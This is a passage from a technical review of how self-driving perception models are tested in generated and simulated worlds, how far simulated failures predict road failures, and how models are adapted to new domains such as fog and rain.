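Baresi and colleagues deliberately based their generated images on an ordinary simulator. They argued that simulators learned from data lack reliable physics and get collisions wrong, partly because their training data contain no collisions. Self-driving companies are building learned simulators anyway, because they can imitate several sensors at once and keep a scene consistent over time.

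One kind is the generative world model, which in driving is a network that takes the current scene and the car's next movement and generates what the sensors would record next.

Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates both camera images and lidar data, adapted from Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind. Waymo says the model can generate events its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a flooded cul-de-sac, because Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the road and other traffic, or make the car take a different path from the one recorded. This is the company's own account, and it includes no measurements of how closely the simulations match reality.

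*Apollo World* (2026) describes a Baidu system that generates images for ten cameras and scans for four lidars together. It was trained on 55,000 recorded 30-second scenes. The network shares information between sensors with overlapping views, so a car leaving one camera's view enters the next with the same shape and colour. In Baidu's example of heavy rain, the lidar scan changes too, with fewer points returned from the wet road. This addresses a weakness of the CARLA tests, where the lidar stayed the same in every condition.

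In the same example, Baidu keeps the positions of all vehicles fixed while a prompt changes a clear day to rain, night or snow. This isolates the effect of appearance, but real drivers slow down and leave larger gaps in snow. Other vehicles in Apollo World can react to the test car, but Baidu trained them to avoid collisions, and a backup planner normally takes over when one of them is about to crash. A distracted driver would get out of the way less reliably, so the simulated traffic could hide a dangerous manoeuvre by the test car. Baidu's engineers can switch off the backup planner and make the traffic more aggressive.

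*GAIA-2* (2025), a world model from the British company Wayve, generates matching video for several cameras in British, American and German settings. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, according to EVMagz, and can show the same scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it. That could help to test how much performance drops when a manufacturer moves a camera. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that results in GAIA-3 closely match real driving and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold. That share could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, which is a large difference for a tester.

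Neural rendering stays closer to a particular recording. Gaussian splatting, a common form, represents a street as many coloured, partly transparent blobs and draws them from the simulated car's current position. It works less well for anything the recording did not capture. According to *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025), a single drive past a scene leaves the reconstruction incomplete, which limits the viewpoints a tester can use. *Cam2Sim*, by Jannussi and colleagues, does not yet reconstruct moving objects.

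Baidu combines the two approaches by using its world model to repair the rendered images. On scenes with visible flaws or inserted objects, this reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance between these images and real ones from 78.3 to 24.7. The repaired images look much better, but the network has to make up anything the recording didn't capture.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a tester can compare a reconstruction with its source recording, at least in part. When a world model generates a new future, there is no recording to compare it with. Neural rendering is therefore easier to check, but a world model can produce conditions that differ more from the recorded ones.

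### When the generated world hides the failure

A closed-loop test is useful only if the generated world responds correctly to the car. Oefinger and colleagues checked this for two openly available world models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 scenes with a command such as "turn" or "stop", then used another network to identify the movement in the resulting video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
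|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower looks more realistic) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that follow the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m (half a lane) | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked more realistic but followed the commands less often. If the system under test brakes and the generated car keeps moving, the test may record a crash that the system would have avoided. The test may also miss a crash if the system fails to brake and the generated car stops anyway.

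The training data partly explain this. A world model learns the probability p(o′ | o, a) of the next observation o′, given the current observation o and the action a. The recordings it learns from show competent drivers, so they contain few examples of what follows a bad action. When a faulty driving system takes a bad action, the model has to predict the result from those few examples.

Recorded drives also rarely end in a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines the effect of this by having world models continue 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions from half a second before impact. Vista generated a collision in 9 scenes, so a tester relying on it would have missed the other 91 crashes. Another model, GEM, generated a collision in 12. In the scenes without a collision, the car slowed down against its instructions, the gap ahead stopped closing, or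 the other vehicle swerved or vanished.

A new model trained on a mix of ordinary drives and accident videos generated 86 of the 100 collisions. It also produced a false collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident dataset, but in no more than 1% of clips from nuScenes, so it had not simply learned to end every dashcam video with a crash. *ReSim* (2025) addresses the same shortage of bad-driving recordings by adding some from a simulator, where a car can drive dangerously without hurting anyone.

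Physical errors are also common. In *WorldLens* (2025), six driving world models averaged only 2.3 to 2.6 out of 10 for physical plausibility. Like Vista and Epona, these are research models. The newer systems from Waymo, Baidu and Wayve may do better, but there is no agreed way to show it. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that policymakers have no adequate benchmark for judging a world model intended for safety-critical use.

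Oefinger and colleagues propose a series of requirements that a world model should meet before its simulated tests count as safety evidence. First, its video must look good, though this alone proves nothing about safety. Second, the model must respond to the car's actions, and its developers must state the conditions and length of simulation for which its responses are valid. Third, the developers must be able to tell whether a failure came from the driving system or the world model. Finally, simulated results must match results measured on real roads.

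A company that can generate a rare event may still miss the failure that event causes. Waymo's examples from early 2026 included a flooded street. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese column on world models and roadworks, reports that in May Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones at speed. The column warns against simply blaming the world model, since a familiar hazard can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that no list of scenarios covers. It suggests that companies also quickly turn each real failure into new tests.

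## Does a failure found in simulation predict a failure on the road?

A simulated failure predicts a real one only if four things are true. The perception model's errors must affect how a car drives when the model's outputs steer it. The simulated car must behave like the physical one. The model must base its output on the same parts of the scene in simulation and on the road. The mix of conditions in the tests must match the mix on the road, or the tester must be able to correct for the difference.

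Most research covers only part of this chain. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that 94% measured the reality gap or checked a method for closing it. Only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measure, such as image similarity and driving behaviour. Even those studies do not necessarily show that more realistic images make simulated tests pass and fail where real ones do. The evidence for the four links comes from tests of models with fixed weights, not from adapting models to new domains.

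### Do component errors matter in closed loop?

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online testing on Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three steering networks from the Udacity competition. They generated 90 drives in the commercial simulator PreScan and described each by 32 properties, such as road type, weather and speed.

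In the component-level test, the simulator drove the car and recorded images with the correct steering angles. A network passed if its average error on those images was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Result over 90 drives | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
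| Passed component-level, failed closed-loop | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed component-level, passed closed-loop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The component-level and closed-loop tests disagreed on 46% of drives for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Of the 76 drives that failed the component-level test, 74 also failed in closed loop, so a component-level failure was a reliable warning. A pass was a poor predictor of closed-loop success, since 77% of the 194 drives that passed still failed in closed loop, hardly better than the 83% failure rate over all drives.

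Small errors can add up when nothing corrects them. On one drive, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre. If the front wheels of a car with 2.7 metres between its axles stay turned 1 degree too far left, the car drifts 1.5 metres in about 21 metres of road, which takes less than 3 seconds at 30 km/h. In a component-level test, the network never receives images taken from the wrong part of the lane, because the car that recorded them was always in the right place.

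Part of the disagreement comes from a lenient threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees because a car heading 2.5 degrees away from its lane at 30 km/h drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds. But the networks set a steering angle, not a heading. Holding the front wheels 2.5 degrees off would curve the car's path and carry it about 4 metres sideways in that time. The researchers report that halving the threshold changes the counts but not the conclusion. The comparison is also between an average error and the car's worst position, so one badly taken bend can cause a failure while barely raising the average.

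The 83% failure rate is weak evidence of how often the networks would fail on real roads, because they were trained on real images but drove in simulated ones. On matched sequences, Chauffeur's average error differed by more than 2.5 degrees between simulated and real images in a third of cases, and it was always worse on the simulated ones. For the other two networks, the difference exceeded 2.5 degrees in fewer than 5% of cases.

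Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which component-level testing could replace closed-loop simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right 71% of the time. They were better at predicting disagreement: on curved roads, Autumn's two results differed in about 95% of cases. A component-level test can therefore rule out a bad steering network, but passing it is not enough to approve one. Component-level failures may be less predictive for object detectors, because briefly missing an object can be harmless.

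### Does the simulated car behave like the physical one?

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and track. They trained each of three lane-keeping designs (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) twice, once on 30 laps of the real track and once on 30 laps of the simulated one, so every comparison between the real and simulated cars involves different weights as well as a different environment.

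In normal driving, steering angles showed no statistically significant difference between the simulator and the physical car, but position in the lane did. Someone who compared only steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. The physical car turned more sharply and corrected itself more often, perhaps because its motors respond with a delay and its camera images contain more noise.

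The researchers then applied 19 kinds of image corruption, at five strengths, to the live camera images of both the physical and the simulated car. They scored each failure by how badly and how early the car left the track. The score was the same in 58% of the 285 settings, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

By the paper's counts, about nine in ten of the settings that caused failures in simulation also did so on the real track. Overall, 72% of settings caused failures on the real track. But of the 86 settings that the paper counts as successful in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real track. Simulated failures therefore predicted the real result more reliably than simulated passes did. The simulated and real tests used the same corruption filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether simulated fog predicts failures in real fog.

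Uncertainty helped to identify tests that passed in simulation but failed on the real track. Stocco and colleagues ran each network many times on the same image with some of its units randomly switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Repeating on the real track only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have halved the number of physical tests and caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures. The paper reports the 4 missed failures as 5%, which is their share of all 86 passes, but they are 16% of the hidden failures.

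An attack using an image pattern designed to push the steering to one side was less harmful on the real track than in simulation in 16 of 36 settings, and it was never more harmful.

#### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

*Mind the Gap!* showed that the two worlds differ but not which part of the simulator was responsible. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) addresses this by comparing four ways of testing a similar small car:

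- **Software-in-the-loop** simulates both the car and its sensors.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop** moves a physical car but feeds the driving system simulated sensor data from the matching position.
- **Mixed reality** moves a physical car and adds virtual objects to its real sensor data.
- **Real-world testing** uses a physical car, real sensors and real obstacles.

The researchers tested whether two driving systems could follow a track and avoid two obstacles. The end-to-end system was a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images. The modular system found obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and passed their positions to a planner. The table shows how many runs failed.

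| System and scenario | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles near bends | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near bends | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
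| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation gave false alarms for the end-to-end system near bends and overestimated how well the same system would perform in the unfamiliar room. It also missed every failure of the modular system.

The simulated car moved differently from the physical one. Given the same steering commands, its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. It also travelled 30% further on the same throttle commands, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower average speed the paper reports for it. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these movement errors, as expected, because it uses a physical car. But the end-to-end system still failed all five runs near bends, so these errors were not the main cause.

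Perception caused the difference between the simulated and real results. Structural similarity (SSIM), a score that reaches 1 for identical images, was 0.21 between simulated and real camera images of obstacles and 0.93 between mixed-reality and real ones. Most of a mixed-reality image is a real camera image, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Better evidence comes from a further test of the modular system that bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The earlier real failures had come from detecting obstacles too late, and the simulated depth sensor had too little noise to reproduce that.

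With so few runs, the identical results for mixed reality and the real world do not show that the true failure rates are equal. A system that fails 4 of 8 runs could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The car was also slow and light, had almost no suspension, and ran indoors without traffic or weather, and the simulator's graphics were basic. The researchers expect similar problems in full-size cars and industrial simulators, but of a different size, which cannot be estimated from this study.

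#### Simulation as a supplement to real driving

A simulator can be useful without matching reality exactly if its errors are consistent. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs recorded drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes and compares them on the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the lane's centre. The simulated and real values had a correlation above 0.9 on both measures.

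*Sim2Val* uses a statistical method called control variates to make real-world averages more precise with this correlation. Suppose the simulated car comes closer to other vehicles in the paired scenes than in a larger set of simulated scenes. The paired scenes are then probably harder than average, so the method adjusts the real-world average to correct for that. At intersections, 138 paired drives and a larger set of simulated drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have.

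This result is much more encouraging than those from the small cars, but it concerns a different quantity, the average distances in scenes that a car has already driven through. A simulator could reproduce those distances well and still fail to reproduce the rare moments when a detector misses a pedestrian.

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough to test planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. One also said that a network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a car's computer, so a test of the original network may not apply to the version on the road.

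### Does the model use the same evidence in both domains?

Suppose a network steers correctly around a bend in both a real image and its simulated copy, but relies on the lane markings in the real image and the skyline in the copy. If a tester adds fog that hides the skyline, the network fails in simulation but might not fail on the road. If the tester instead wears away the simulated lane markings, the network passes the test, but the real car may leave its lane where the markings are worn.

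Most measures of simulator quality would miss this difference. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of similarity: between images, between a network's outputs, and between its internal features. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) added decisive-feature fidelity, which compares only the parts of each image that determine the output. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more strictly.

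#### How the comparison works

The method looks for the smallest change to an image that moves the model's output by a set amount. Starting from image x, it adjusts the pixels of a copy, x′, to minimise

J(x′) = (s(x′) − s_target)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′)

Here s is a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering value, and s_target is the model's original output shifted by 0.1. The second term penalises large changes. TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the third term discourages scattered specks. Among the versions that achieve at least 80% of the shift, the method keeps x*, the one that changes the image least.

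The decisive map M(x) is the absolute difference between x* and x at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. Its values are high where a small change has a strong effect on the output. The method makes one map for the real image and one for the synthetic image, reduces both to a 16 × 16 grid, and computes

DFF = (1/256) × Σ [M(real) − M(synthetic)]²

with the sum taken over the 256 grid cells. Despite the name "fidelity", a lower value means a closer match.

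A related version shows which objects account for a mismatch. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, label each grid cell with a class such as road, building or sky, and average the decisive map over the cells of each class:

c_k = (sum of M over cells of class k) / (number of cells of class k)

They then compare these averages between the two images. On 2,126 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, terrain, walls and sky influenced a steering network more in the synthetic images than in the real ones, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings influenced it less. An engineer could use these results to decide which parts of a simulator to improve, although small objects fill so few cells that their scores are unreliable.

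#### What the tests found

For the stricter test, Safaei and colleagues trained ten diffusion-based image generators and used each to make synthetic versions of the same 96 KITTI images. One generator learned only to reproduce the target images. Of the other nine, three also learned to preserve the driving models' outputs, three to match the decisive maps, and three to match the class averages. The researchers compared the images using three models with fixed weights: a steering network and the two parts of the YOLOP network that mark the drivable area and the lane lines.

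Output agreement and DFF were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations of +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. If similar outputs implied similar evidence, the correlation would be strongly negative, because higher agreement would go with lower DFF. Realism, assessed with a learned measure of visual similarity, was also weakly correlated with DFF, by no more than 0.22 in either direction.

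In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), an image scored relatively well on appearance and output agreement but relatively badly on its decisive map. That is close to the 13.5% the researchers calculate would occur if the two rankings were unrelated.

Weak correlations can also come from a noisy measure. Safaei and colleagues also made the maps with a simpler method, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The two methods agreed well for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The synthetic images were a weak basis for comparison too. Average output agreement was only 0.32 for steering and 0.12 for lane lines on scales where 1 is perfect, and the three generators tuned for steering produced visibly broken scenes. Removing those three generators still did not produce a strong correlation.

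The measure does detect a large, deliberate change in which part of the image a network relies on. The researchers trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering value from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original network's outputs equally well. But the DFF between the original and the patch-reading copy was 2.1 times the DFF between the original and the road-using copy, and the decisive map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance. A similar experiment with YOLOP did not work.

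Results conflict on whether DFF can be used to improve a simulator. Safaei and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Fidelity* that using a small network to adjust a generator's settings brought the decisive maps closer together. The 2026 study retrained whole generators instead, and none of the guided versions matched the maps significantly better than the plain one for any of the three models. The study used 96 image pairs, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also changed both the training method and the test images, so it can't show which change removed the earlier gain.

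Decisive maps therefore help choose which simulated scenes a person should inspect, but a good score is not enough reason to trust a simulated test. None of these studies involved driving a car, so nobody has yet shown that scenes with matching maps also produce matching failures.

### Does the mix of tests match the road?

Even if every simulated failure were real, counting them would not give a failure rate. Test generators search for failures, so they produce far more dust storms and sharp bends than a car normally meets. For example, converting the 600 failures that Baresi and colleagues found with diffusion models into failures per kilometre would require knowing how common each condition is.

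Importance weighting corrects for such differences. It counts a test result more heavily if its condition is rarer in the tests than on the road, and less heavily if it is more common:

average on the road = average over tests of w(x) × ℓ(x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the result of test x, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The share of cases like x is p(x) in the tests and q(x) on the road.

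Suppose a company runs 900 tests on dry roads, with 9 failures, and 100 on wet roads, with 8. The raw failure rate is 17 in 1,000, or 1.7%. The company now wants to operate in a city where 40% of driving is on wet roads. Each dry test gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and each wet test a weight of 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The corrected rate is

(9 × 0.67 + 8 × 4) / 1,000 = 3.8%

The correction makes the estimate less certain, because it now depends mostly on 8 wet-road failures. If chance had produced 4 or 12 instead, the estimate would have been 2.2% or 5.4%. Large weights also magnify other errors. If half of the wet-road failures were false alarms caused by the simulator, each false alarm would count four times.

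#### Weighting real road tests

Real driving conditions are hard to sort into categories such as wet and dry. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, instead uses a neural network to compress each recorded situation into 64 numbers, so that similar situations get similar numbers.

The classifier that predicts which week a situation came from uses these numbers, and it can compare regions in the same way. If its accuracy is a, the two mixes of situations differ by at least 2(a − 0.5), on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The difference was about 0.07 between weeks in one region and about 0.33 between regions in the same week.

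For moderate differences, the method searches for the groups of situations responsible. Between weeks, it found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. Each such group k gets the weight

w_k = min(q_k / p_k, B)

and all other situations keep a weight of 1. The cap B prevents a few rare cases from dominating the result, but it also leaves part of the difference uncorrected.

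The researchers used one week's data to estimate how often the car would drive uncomfortably in two other weeks. The corrected estimates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the measured values in relative terms, so for a true rate of 10%, the estimate would be between about 9.9% and 10.1%.

This was an easy case because the weeks were already similar. When two mixes differ too much, as they might after a move to a new city, the method reports a global shift and makes no local correction. The result also depends on the network's design, since versions that used 128 numbers instead of 64 found no groups to correct.

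The method is also limited for perception because its network receives the positions, speeds and sizes of road users and the layout of the road, but no camera images. Two identical traffic situations, one in clear air and one in fog, could therefore get the same 64 numbers and the same weight. Weighting assumes that situations the method treats as alike have the same chance of failure, and fog breaks that assumption unless it changes how the traffic moves. The researchers measured discomfort, which depends largely on movement, so their results do not show how well the method would correct a detector's miss rate.

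Reweighting test results cannot correct for a condition that the tests left out. The weight for a condition x is q(x) / p(x), its frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the tests, which is undefined when p(x) is zero. Suppose a car fails in 1% of tests, none of them on ice, and ice makes up 2% of driving in its new city. If the 1% rate holds for the rest of its driving, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.98%, if the car never fails on ice, to 2.98%, if it always does. More tests on dry roads would not narrow that range.

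## How are perception models adapted to a new domain?

The tests described so far alter a model's inputs and keep its weights fixed. To make the model fail less often in a new domain, engineers have to change the weights.

The most direct way to adapt a model is to label images from the target domain and train on them, but labeling is slow. *DAFormer* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that labeling every pixel takes 1.5 hours for one Cityscapes image and 3.3 hours for an image taken in bad weather. At 3.3 hours each, ACDC's 1,600 training images would take one person about three years of full-time work to label.

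Unsupervised domain adaptation avoids this by training on labelled images from the source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain. Some other methods need less data.

| Method | Source data | Target data | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial alignment | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Before deployment |
| Self-training | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Before deployment |
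| Training on translated images | Labelled images | Unlabelled images, sometimes only one | Before deployment |
| Training on a simulated copy of the target domain | Labelled images | No recordings, but detailed maps | Before deployment |
| Source-free adaptation | None, only the trained model | Unlabelled images | Before deployment |
| Test-time adaptation | None, only the trained model | Whatever the car is receiving | During driving |

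### Adversarial alignment

A pixel-labelling network has an encoder that turns an image into features and a head that turns those features into labels. If foggy streets produce different features from clear ones, a head trained on clear streets will mislabel the foggy ones. Adversarial alignment trains the encoder to produce features that look the same in both domains.

It does this with a third network, a domain classifier, which receives the features and guesses whether the image came from the source or the target domain. The objective is

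min over E and H, max over D: L_label(H(E(x_S)), y_S) − λ L_domain(D(E(x)), d)

Here E is the encoder, H the head and D the domain classifier. The image x_S comes from the source domain and has labels y_S, while x is an image from either domain and d is its domain. The first term uses only source images because it needs labels, while the second uses images from both domains because it needs only d, which the engineer always knows.

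The domain classifier learns to lower its error, L_domain, while the encoder learns to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between the two lets ordinary training do both at once. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder, so the encoder's update raises L_domain instead of lowering it. If the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to near 50%, the features no longer show whether an image contains fog.

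Like CycleGAN's discriminators, the classifier does not detect whether the right objects have been matched across domains. If the encoder gave pedestrians in fog the same features as lamp posts in clear weather, the classifier could still be completely unable to distinguish foggy images from clear ones.

Researchers usually measure adaptation by training on GTA, a set of 24,966 labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and testing on Cityscapes. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists a score of 37.1% mIoU without adaptation and higher scores for three early adversarial methods: 42.4% for AdaptSeg, 45.5% for ADVENT and 46.5% for PatchAlign. AdaptSeg and ADVENT apply the domain classifier to the network's output instead of its features.

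Scores did not improve for every class. AdaptSeg raised the score for roads from 53.8% to 86.5% and for cars from 44.1% to 73.7%, but lowered it for riders from 35.3% to 27.6%. All three methods scored lower on both people and riders than the network they started from. Roads and cars fill much of a street image, so making them look alike in both domains may do more to fool a domain classifier than doing the same for a few cyclists.

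### One foggy image in self-training

Self-training replaces the missing labels with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as correct. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student is trained in the ordinary way. The teacher produces the pseudo-labels, and its weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

Suppose engineers want to adapt a network trained on clear Cityscapes images to fog, and one unlabelled photograph shows a foggy street. The probabilities below are invented, but the procedure is from *DAFormer*.

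1. The teacher receives the photograph unaltered and computes class probabilities for every pixel. It gives the road ahead 99% for "road" and a car 20 metres away 98% for "car". A pedestrian 80 metres away is a faint vertical smudge, with 55% for "pole" and 40% for "person".
2. The most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, so the pedestrian's pixels get the label "pole".
3. The software computes a weight q for the image, which is the share of pixels where the teacher's top probability exceeds 0.968. If 70% of the pixels pass, q is 0.7.
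4. The student receives a harder version of the photograph, with altered colours, some blur, and pieces of a labelled Cityscapes image pasted in. The pasted pieces keep their correct labels.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower its error on the pseudo-labels, −q × log(probability of the pseudo-label) at each pixel, and its error on a correctly labelled clear image.
6. The teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

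φ_(t+1) = α φ_t + (1 − α) θ_t

With α at 0.999, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way toward the student's at each step, so one bad batch of images hardly affects the pseudo-labels.

By the time the same photograph comes up again, the student has trained on many nearer cars and people in fog that the teacher labelled correctly. Some of this training has carried over to the teacher, which may now give the smudge 60% for "person".

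The error can also grow. Suppose the student is already right and assigns the smudge a probability of 60% for "person" and 30% for "pole". The wrong pseudo-label then produces a loss of −0.7 × ln 0.3, or 0.84, at each of those pixels, and training pushes the student towards "pole". The teacher then shifts the same way. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) describes this as confirmation bias.

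Many methods train the student only on pixels where the teacher's confidence is above a threshold. The student then learns mostly from the easy parts of each image and not from the parts it needs help with, such as a distant pedestrian who appears as a smudge. Cheon and colleagues try to recover more of the image with the Segment Anything Model, a general network that outlines objects without naming them. If all the confident pixels inside an outline have the same pseudo-label, their method gives that label to every pixel inside the outline. This helps with a bicycle wheel that the teacher has half recognised, but not with an object that has no confident pixels.

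### DAFormer, MIC and the results since

*DAFormer* (2021) scored 68.3% on adaptation from GTA, a set of video game images, to Cityscapes, a set of real street images. The previous best method, ProDA, had scored 57.5%. Most earlier researchers had kept an old network, DeepLabV2, so that their results would be comparable. Hoyer and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, which weighs relations between all parts of an image, and found that the transformer needed extra measures to avoid overfitting to the video game images.

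A basic version of the new network scored 51.8%. Starting training with very small weight changes raised the score to 58.2%, and showing images with rare classes more often raised it to 64.0%. With this sampling, a class that covers 0.1% of the pixels is chosen about 2.5 times as often as one that covers 1%. Otherwise, the first images of bicycles may appear late in training, after the teacher network has mislabelled bicycles for thousands of steps. Penalizing changes to features learned from ordinary photographs raised the score to 66.2%, and smaller changes accounted for the rest of the improvement.

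*MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) addresses classes that look alike up close, such as road and pavement. It hides 70% of the target image behind randomly placed square patches and trains the student to label the whole image, using pseudo-labels the teacher made from the complete image. To label a hidden stretch of pavement, the student has to use its surroundings, such as the kerb. Adding MIC to HRDA, a successor to DAFormer that works at full resolution, raised the overall score from 73.8% to 75.9% and the pavement score from 74.4% to 80.1%. The masking happens only in training, so the finished network runs no slower in the car.

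Recent gains on this benchmark are small. *VFM-UDA++* (2025) reached 76.6% with a pretrained foundation model of 27 million parameters, less than a third of MIC's size. *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) added another masking task to MIC and reached 77.5%. Cheon and colleagues report a gain of 1.3 points over their baseline.

| Method | GTA to Cityscapes (mIoU, %) |
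|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.1 |
| AdaptSeg (2018) | 42.4 |
| ADVENT (2019) | 45.5 |
| ProDA (2021) | 57.5 |
| DAFormer (2021) | 68.3 |
| HRDA (2022) | 73.8 |
| HRDA with MIC (2022) | 75.9 |
| VFM-UDA++, small version (2025) | 76.6 |
| MIC with masked representation modelling (2025) | 77.5 |

This progress came partly from better adaptation and partly from better networks. On the old DeepLabV2 network, Hoyer and colleagues measured 44.2% for adversarial training and 64.2% for HRDA with MIC. Using HRDA with MIC on the newer network added another 11.7 points. SegFormer, a transformer, scored 45.6% after training on GTA alone, so switching to a better network helped slightly more than adapting the old one adversarially.

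*MIC* also reports that the DAFormer network, adapted with MIC, reaches 90.6% of the score it gets when trained on Cityscapes labels (70.6% against 77.9%). That ratio overstates the effect of adaptation, because SegFormer reaches 60% by the same measure with no adaptation. Measured from that baseline, adaptation closed about three quarters of the gap to training on Cityscapes labels.

For bad weather, the usual test is adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC. ADVENT scored 32.7% on it, DAFormer 55.4% and MIC 70.4%. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reached 72.9%, and *ICM*, which rebuilds MIC on DINOv3, reports beating earlier methods by more than 1.9 points. Adaptation with unlabelled images now comes close to the 75.0% that HRNet reached using ACDC's labels, but HRNet is an older design, and a current network trained with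 the same labels would probably do better.

Object detectors have also improved, at least in artificial fog. On Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to Cityscapes images, an early adversarial detector scored 32.0% mAP and MIC scored 47.6%. The score for detecting people rose from 38.3% to 50.9%.

Pseudo-labels remain a problem even with a stronger pretrained network. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) tested plain teacher-student training with DINOv2 on a harder task, in which the network must also separate individual objects. With synthetic images as the source, this training added 3.7 points on Cityscapes but almost nothing on Vistas, another dataset of real streets. Filtering out doubtful pseudo-labels added another 4.0 points on Cityscapes and 1.4 on Vistas.

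### Training on translated images

Engineers can also use an image-translation model, such as CycleGAN, to redraw labelled source images in the style of the target domain, then train the perception model on the results. Testers often use the same translation models. The original labels can be reused as long as the translation leaves every object where it was.

*ASTAD* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 labelled GTA images and a single unlabelled photograph of a real street. Diffusion models can copy the photograph's style without further training, but they need information about which parts of it are road and which are tree. Otherwise they may add leaf texture to the asphalt, and a network trained on those images will learn to classify leafy surfaces as road.

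The method first makes a rough label map for the photograph. It uses DINO, a pretrained image network, to compute features for the labelled game image, then averages them within each class, such as road or car. Each patch of the photograph gets the class whose average feature is closest to its own. While the diffusion model redraws the game image, the method repeats this comparison at finer resolution using several of the model's layers, and updates the map wherever all of them give the same class. Road in the game image then takes its texture only from road in the photograph.

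The method also restrains itself when the photograph has little to copy from. For a class that covers N_c pixels of the game image and N_s pixels of the photograph, the share of the original look that one step preserves is

β = sigmoid(8 × (N_c − N_s) / (N_c + N_s))

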